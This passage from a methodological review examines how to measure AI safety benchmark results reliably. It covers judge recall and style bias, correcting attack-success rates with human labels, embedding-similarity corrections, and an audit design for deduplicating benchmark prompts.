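A judge with low recall weakens the result further. If a perfect judge flagged no replies to 520 independent prompts, the result would rule out true rates of harmful replies above about 0.6% at 95% confidence. If the judge caught only one harmful reply in five, the same result would rule out only rates above 2.9%, and calculating that limit would require knowing the judge's recall. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, concludes that a flagged rate of 0% sets no upper limit on the true rate without separate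 human labels.

Clean results from contamination tests have the same weakness. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examined tests that give a model the opening of a maths problem and check whether it can complete the text. When the opening was 80% of the problem, the strictest check still flagged 8.6% of the problems that should have come out clean. These tests may also miss contamination. When heavily flagged models were trained further, the resulting models showed almost no recall of the benchmark, although the original models had probably seen it.

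## Which tests and corrections work?

Before correcting a similarity score, a researcher needs to know how much of it comes from wording. Feng, Shafiei and colleagues (2026), in *When Respondents Are Scarce*, compared five versions of similarity on a 38-item questionnaire about resource use in industrial parks. The questionnaire has four or five items on each of nine topics, so items on the same topic should be more alike than items on different topics. They measured the gap as

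contrast = (mean similarity within topics − mean similarity between topics) / standard deviation of all similarities

| Version | How they computed it | Share of raw contrast | What it can wrongly remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Cosine similarity of the original items | 100% | Nothing |
| Surface features only | Similarity predicted from shared words, character strings, opening words and length | 82.9% | Meaning expressed in different words |
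| Surface features regressed out | What remains of the raw similarity after subtracting that prediction | 63.3% | Meaning that shared words express |
| Repeated wording removed | Similarity after deleting every token found in at least half the items | 85.1% | Words that recur because they name the subject |
| Average over paraphrases | Similarity between the averages of 30 rewordings per item, with the questionnaire's stock phrases banned | 83.7% | Details that the rewordings drop |

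The second and third shares add up to more than 100% because each version has its own standard deviation. They also can't be read as the shares due to wording and meaning. A regression on shared words removes stock phrasing, but it also removes overlap that comes from the subject, such as the word "recycling" in two items about recycling. It can also miss some effects of wording, since the listed features don't capture everything about style.

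Deleting repeated wording is a weak test here. A phrase that appears in all five items on one topic occurs in only 13% of the questionnaire, so the deletion rule keeps it, even though this kind of template makes a topic's items look alike.

Averaging the embeddings of paraphrases deals with such phrases, but its effect varied greatly by topic. The contrast after averaging ranged from 23.9% to 135.1% of the raw contrast. On two public surveys, of US federal employees and of vocational interests, the overall figures were 107% and 127%. Feng and colleagues think paraphrasing removed accidental overlap between topics. But averaging 30 embeddings also removes random variation, which lowers the standard deviation in the formula and could raise the contrast by itself. They used only one paraphrasing model and one encoder, so the percentages may differ with other models or encoders.

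Averaging over paraphrases may also lose information. *Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning* (2025) used embeddings to predict brain responses to sentences. Averaging more paraphrases improved the predictions, but they were usually still less accurate than predictions from the original sentence.

Averaging over paraphrases could also give a new count of AdvBench's distinct requests that doesn't depend on their stock openings. Someone would have to check the paraphrases, because a language model might soften a harmful request or refuse to rewrite it.

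### Removing directions from the embedding space

Other methods change the embeddings themselves. If e is an embedding, μ the mean of all embeddings and μ̂ the mean scaled to length 1, the two simplest corrections are

subtracting the mean: e − μ

removing the mean's direction: e − (e · μ̂)μ̂

A third method subtracts the mean and then removes the direction along which the centred embeddings vary most. Whitening rescales every direction so that the embeddings vary equally along all of them.

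The invented three-number encoder shows how much the results depend on the collection. Adding a lease question ("How can I get the owner of my flat to send me the lease?") gives a collection of four texts: the cat email (3, 1, 0), the lease email (3, 0, 1), the flat-owner question (1, 2, 0) and the lease question (1, 0, 2). Their mean is (2, 0.75, 0.75). A good correction should make the cat email more similar to the flat-owner question than to the lease email.

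| Correction | Cat email and lease email | Cat email and flat-owner question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Subtract the mean | 0.38 | −0.06 |
| Remove the mean's direction | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Subtract the mean, then remove the leading direction | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Whitening | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| Erase the labelled template | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Removing the mean's direction works because the mean happens to point mostly along the template number. Removing the leading direction fails completely because the requests in this collection vary slightly more by subject (cats or leases) than by template (emails or questions), so the method removes the subject and keeps the template.

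The gains are small on real encoders. Ren and colleagues compared the methods on five encoders, using several hundred benchmark tasks for each. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points.

| Encoder | Length of mean vector | Subtract mean | Remove mean's direction | Remove leading direction | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.59 | +0.62 | +0.56 | −5.18 |
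| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.40 | +0.69 | +0.87 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.22 | +0.23 | +0.26 | −1.79 |
| nomic-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.70 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.19 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.64 |

Removing a random direction instead of the mean's direction changed almost nothing, so the gains depend on which direction is removed. Whitening lowered every encoder's score, probably because it magnifies directions that carry mostly noise. Across 38 encoders, the benefit of removing the mean's direction on classification tasks correlated at 0.72 with the length of the mean vector. Ren and colleagues suggest a cut-off of 0.5 for that length, but it still needs to be tested on encoders they didn't pick for their long mean vectors. The encoder behind the AdvBench count, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, gained nothing from removing the mean's direction.

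A lower average similarity is not evidence that a correction worked, because subtracting the mean lowers it nearly automatically by setting the mean vector to zero. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) subtracted the mean and found that the average cosine between cluster centres fell from 0.362 to 0.002 for a language model and from 0.298 to −0.001 for an image model. Subtracting the mean can also reverse a real effect when comparing groups of texts. For these comparisons, Liu and Shu recommend using the squared distance of each text from its group's centre, calculated among texts of similar length, and running their length-only placebo.

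When researchers know which feature is the nuisance, they can label it and remove it. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) does this with LEACE, a method that removes all linear correlation between the embeddings and the label while changing the embeddings as little as possible. In the last row of the toy example, the label is "email" or "question". One of the paper's tests used summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. Given a German summary, one multilingual encoder ranked the Italian summary of the same case first 17.5% of the time. Erasing the language label raised this to 82.6%. Erasing the source of US Supreme Court summaries also helped all ten encoders, though by less. Performance on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed.

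This is the best result for any correction to embeddings, but the method needs labels and enough items for each label. Erasing the source of English news articles brought no improvement, because the articles came from dozens of outlets and many of them contributed only a few. The method also distorts content that correlates with the label. If every attack in a collection uses one template and no harmless prompt does, erasing the template also erases the difference between the two. Fomin's attempt to remove source information from a jailbreak detector had a similarly mixed result.

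### Changing how a judge decides

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared ways of reducing bias in five judges from 2024 and 2025. To measure the biases, he built 375 pairs of replies:

- 50 pairs with the same content in markdown (headings, lists and bold text) and in plain prose, plus 50 copies in the opposite order
- 50 pairs of identical replies
- 50 pairs in which one reply is a padded version of the other
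- 25 pairs in which one reply is a complete answer and the other is cut to about 40% of its length
- 150 pairs of answers by different models.

The style bias is the share of markdown pairs in which the judge picks markdown minus the share in which it picks prose. It ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of this bias might arise because markdown is easier to read, since the bias was strongest on technical subjects and weakest on creative writing. But on 30 of the pairs, two human raters preferred markdown only 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73–97% of the time.

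Soumik then tested the strategies on two sets with known answers. MT-Bench has human preferences, 24% of which are ties. In each LLMBar pair, one reply is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. "Swap" runs the comparison in both orders and returns a tie if the verdicts differ. "Reasoning" makes the judge analyse the replies before giving a verdict. "Combined" uses both, plus a rubric with five criteria. The table shows changes in agreement with the known answers, in percentage points.

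| Judge | Style bias | MT-Bench: swap | MT-Bench: reasoning | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: swap | LLMBar: reasoning | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −7.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | +4.7 | +2.0 | +7.5 | −1.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | +0.8 | +7.2 | +11.5 | −4.0 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | +3.0 | +1.0 | +4.5 | −6.5 | +4.0 | −13.0 |
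| GPT-4o | 0.10 | +1.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −11.1 | +3.0 | −8.1 |

The combined strategy's gains on MT-Bench for Claude and Flash remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Swapping doubles the cost, and it made every judge less accurate on LLMBar, where a tie is always wrong. Ties are often right on MT-Bench, where Flash and Llama called them on only 4% of pairs at first but on 16% and 20%, respectively, with the combined strategy. This increase may account for part of their gains.

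The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points, but its style bias also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning reduced the bias to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but much of it remained. Reasoning also gave GPT-4o a new preference for padded replies (from −0.04 to 0.26). Soumik recommends putting replies into the same format before judging them, which removes this one feature from the comparison. None of these reply pairs tested safety verdicts.

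Longer instructions do not reliably improve results either. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), which includes newer judges such as Claude Sonnet 5, overall accuracy was 96.6% with the basic prompt and 96.0% with the longest. The longest prompt helped on ambiguous cases, but on cases where human raters nearly all agreed, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 93.6%. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) reports a steeper drop on a different task, answering questions from supplied documents with correct citations. Adding general rules to the prompt cut one small model's passes from 26 out of 30 to 9. A content-only rubric therefore needs to be tested on each judge, and its effect compared with the noise floor.

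Instead of changing the judge's instructions, researchers can model its preferences. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, write

judge's score = β × human score + γ₁ × feature 1 + γ₂ × feature 2 + …

The features might be length or the amount of markdown. The researchers need human labels to estimate each γ and subtract its effect, because the judge's comparisons alone aren't enough. They warn against removing a preference that people share, because that would widen the gap between the judge and people. For a safety score, labelers must therefore judge which reply is more harmful, not which one they prefer.

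### Adjusting a judge's rate to human labels

Even a biased judge can give a usable attack success rate if researchers know how often it is wrong. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) checked the HarmBench classifier against human labels on 596 replies. The published figures imply that the classifier caught 97.4% of the 270 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 52 of the 326 harmless ones, or 16%. If it then flags 20% of 500 replies from a new model, the estimated harmful rate after correcting for both kinds of error is (0.20 − 0.16) / (0.974 − 0.16), or about 5%.

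The adjusted rate is much less certain than it looks, because the recall and false-positive rate are themselves estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the variance of the adjusted rate. With n judged replies, m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful labelled replies, an observed rate p, a true rate θ, a recall r and a false-positive rate f, it is

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r − f)²

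In the example, the 95% margin is about 6.3 percentage points on either side of 5%. Judging an unlimited number of replies would reduce it only to 4.6 points, because the second and third terms don't depend on n. If people labelled 596 of the new model's replies directly, the margin would be 1.7 points.

Checking answers directly often takes fewer human labels than using an AI judge and adjusting its results. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models check each other's answers to exam questions. The adjusted judge would have needed fewer human labels than direct checking in only 6 of 56 pairings, and in none on a second test with images. Even though Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, using it as the judge would have taken four times as many labels as checking the answers by hand. This is because GPT-5.5 was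 usually correct, and a judge can score well by accepting nearly everything.

An adjusted judge becomes worthwhile if one labelled set can be used for many models. The share of harmful replies can differ between those models, but the judge's error rates must be the same. If the classifier's false-positive rate on the new model were 10% instead of 16%, the same observed rate of 20% would mean a true rate of 11%, more than double the first estimate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic, so a pooled error rate is risky for the comparisons that safety researchers make.

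Researchers can correct a judge's overall flag rate by having people label a random sample of the replies being reported, then adding the average difference between the verdicts (human minus judge). For example, if a judge flags 20% of all replies, and in the sample it flags 20% where people flag 7%, the difference is -13 percentage points and the corrected estimate is 7%. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) contrasts methods like this, which rely on how researchers drew the sample, with methods that model the judge's errors and can fail if that error model is wrong. For comparing two models' safety, labeling a separate random sample from each is more dependable.

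Researchers can make such a sample more efficient by dividing the replies into groups and sampling within each. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's replies by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points when each group's share of the labels matched its share of the replies, and 4.56 points when every group got the same number of labels. Simple random sampling would give an error of about 2.8 points, so dividing the labels equally was worse than not grouping.

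### An audit of one similarity threshold

Suppose a team wants to use cosine similarity to remove duplicates from a 500-prompt safety benchmark. It first has to write down what makes two prompts duplicates, for instance that a full answer to one would also answer the other. It then builds pairs of prompts for each combination of same or different template and same or different content.

To build pairs with the same content and different templates, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, asked a language model for loose paraphrases with a different sentence structure, then discarded any whose word overlap with the original was 0.65 or more. For pairs with different content, a test can overrate a model if every pair is also reworded. *Perceptual Reality Transformer* (2025) compared a faithful paraphrase with a sentence of changed meaning.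 The text encoder of CLIP, a model for images and text, ranked the paraphrase higher in 89.6% of cases when the other sentence was both negated and reworded, but did poorly on several kinds of change when the wording stayed nearly the same.

Two people should check every written pair without seeing its score. The team then scores all four kinds of pair. The percentages below are invented and show the share of pairs that reach each threshold.

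| The cat email paired with | Template | Content | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A near copy | Same | Same | 97% | 90% | 70% |
| The flat-owner question | Different | Same | 60% | 35% | 10% |
| The lease email | Same | Different | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The lease question | Different | Different | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0% |

A team that tested only near copies and unrelated pairs (the first and last rows) would choose 0.90 and expect to miss 10% of duplicates and make about a dozen false matches. The middle rows change those expectations greatly, and to calculate by how much, the team has to estimate how common each kind of pair is in the benchmark. Its 500 prompts form 124,750 pairs. Suppose 10% of the pairs share a template and 300 are true duplicates, half of which share a template.

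| Threshold | Duplicates found | Duplicates missed | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 236 | 64 | 3,810 |
| 0.90 | 188 | 112 | 1,244 |
| 0.95 | 120 | 180 | 123 |

No threshold is good enough for automatic deletion. Even at 0.95, half the matches are wrong and 60% of the duplicates remain. The sensible threshold is 0.85, with an LLM judge or a person reading the roughly 4,000 retrieved pairs. The judge should read both texts together. *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) used pairs matched for word overlap, so that classifiers couldn't rely on wording to identify paraphrases. A classifier could recognise paraphrases from a model's activations when the model processed both sentences together. Classifiers given separate embeddings did worse, even after training on 49,000 pairs. The sentences came from one family of paraphrase tests, but such pairs are a useful source of hard cases for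 the audit.

Almost all the false matches come from the third row, so the team should focus there. If 2 of 200 such pairs reach 0.95, the measured rate is 1%, but the 95% interval is about 0.1% to 3.6%, which corresponds to 15 to 440 false matches in the benchmark. If the 200 pairs use only ten templates, the effective sample size is smaller and the interval is wider. Unrelated pairs need a much larger sample because their error rate is so low, but the team can draw thousands at random and read only the few that reach the threshold.

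The team should choose the threshold on some templates and measure its errors on others. It should then repeat the audit on a benchmark from a different source without changing the threshold. Fomin tested detectors on unseen collections for the same reason. If the figure in the third row rises from 30% to 60% on the new source, reviewers will have about twice as many pairs to read. If the figure in the second row falls, the audit will miss more duplicates, and nobody will review them.

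The audit can only find effects of features that the team varied. If every written pair is in English and of similar length, the audit can't show how translation or length affects the scores. If one language model wrote all the paraphrases, every pair shares that model's writing habits, and the audit can't detect their effect. It also can't separate the effects of two features that always occur together, such as a password-theft request and the opening instructions in Mosscap. The audit relies on the team's definition of "same" without testing it, and it doesn't measure the correlation of outcomes, which determines the benchmark's effective sample size.
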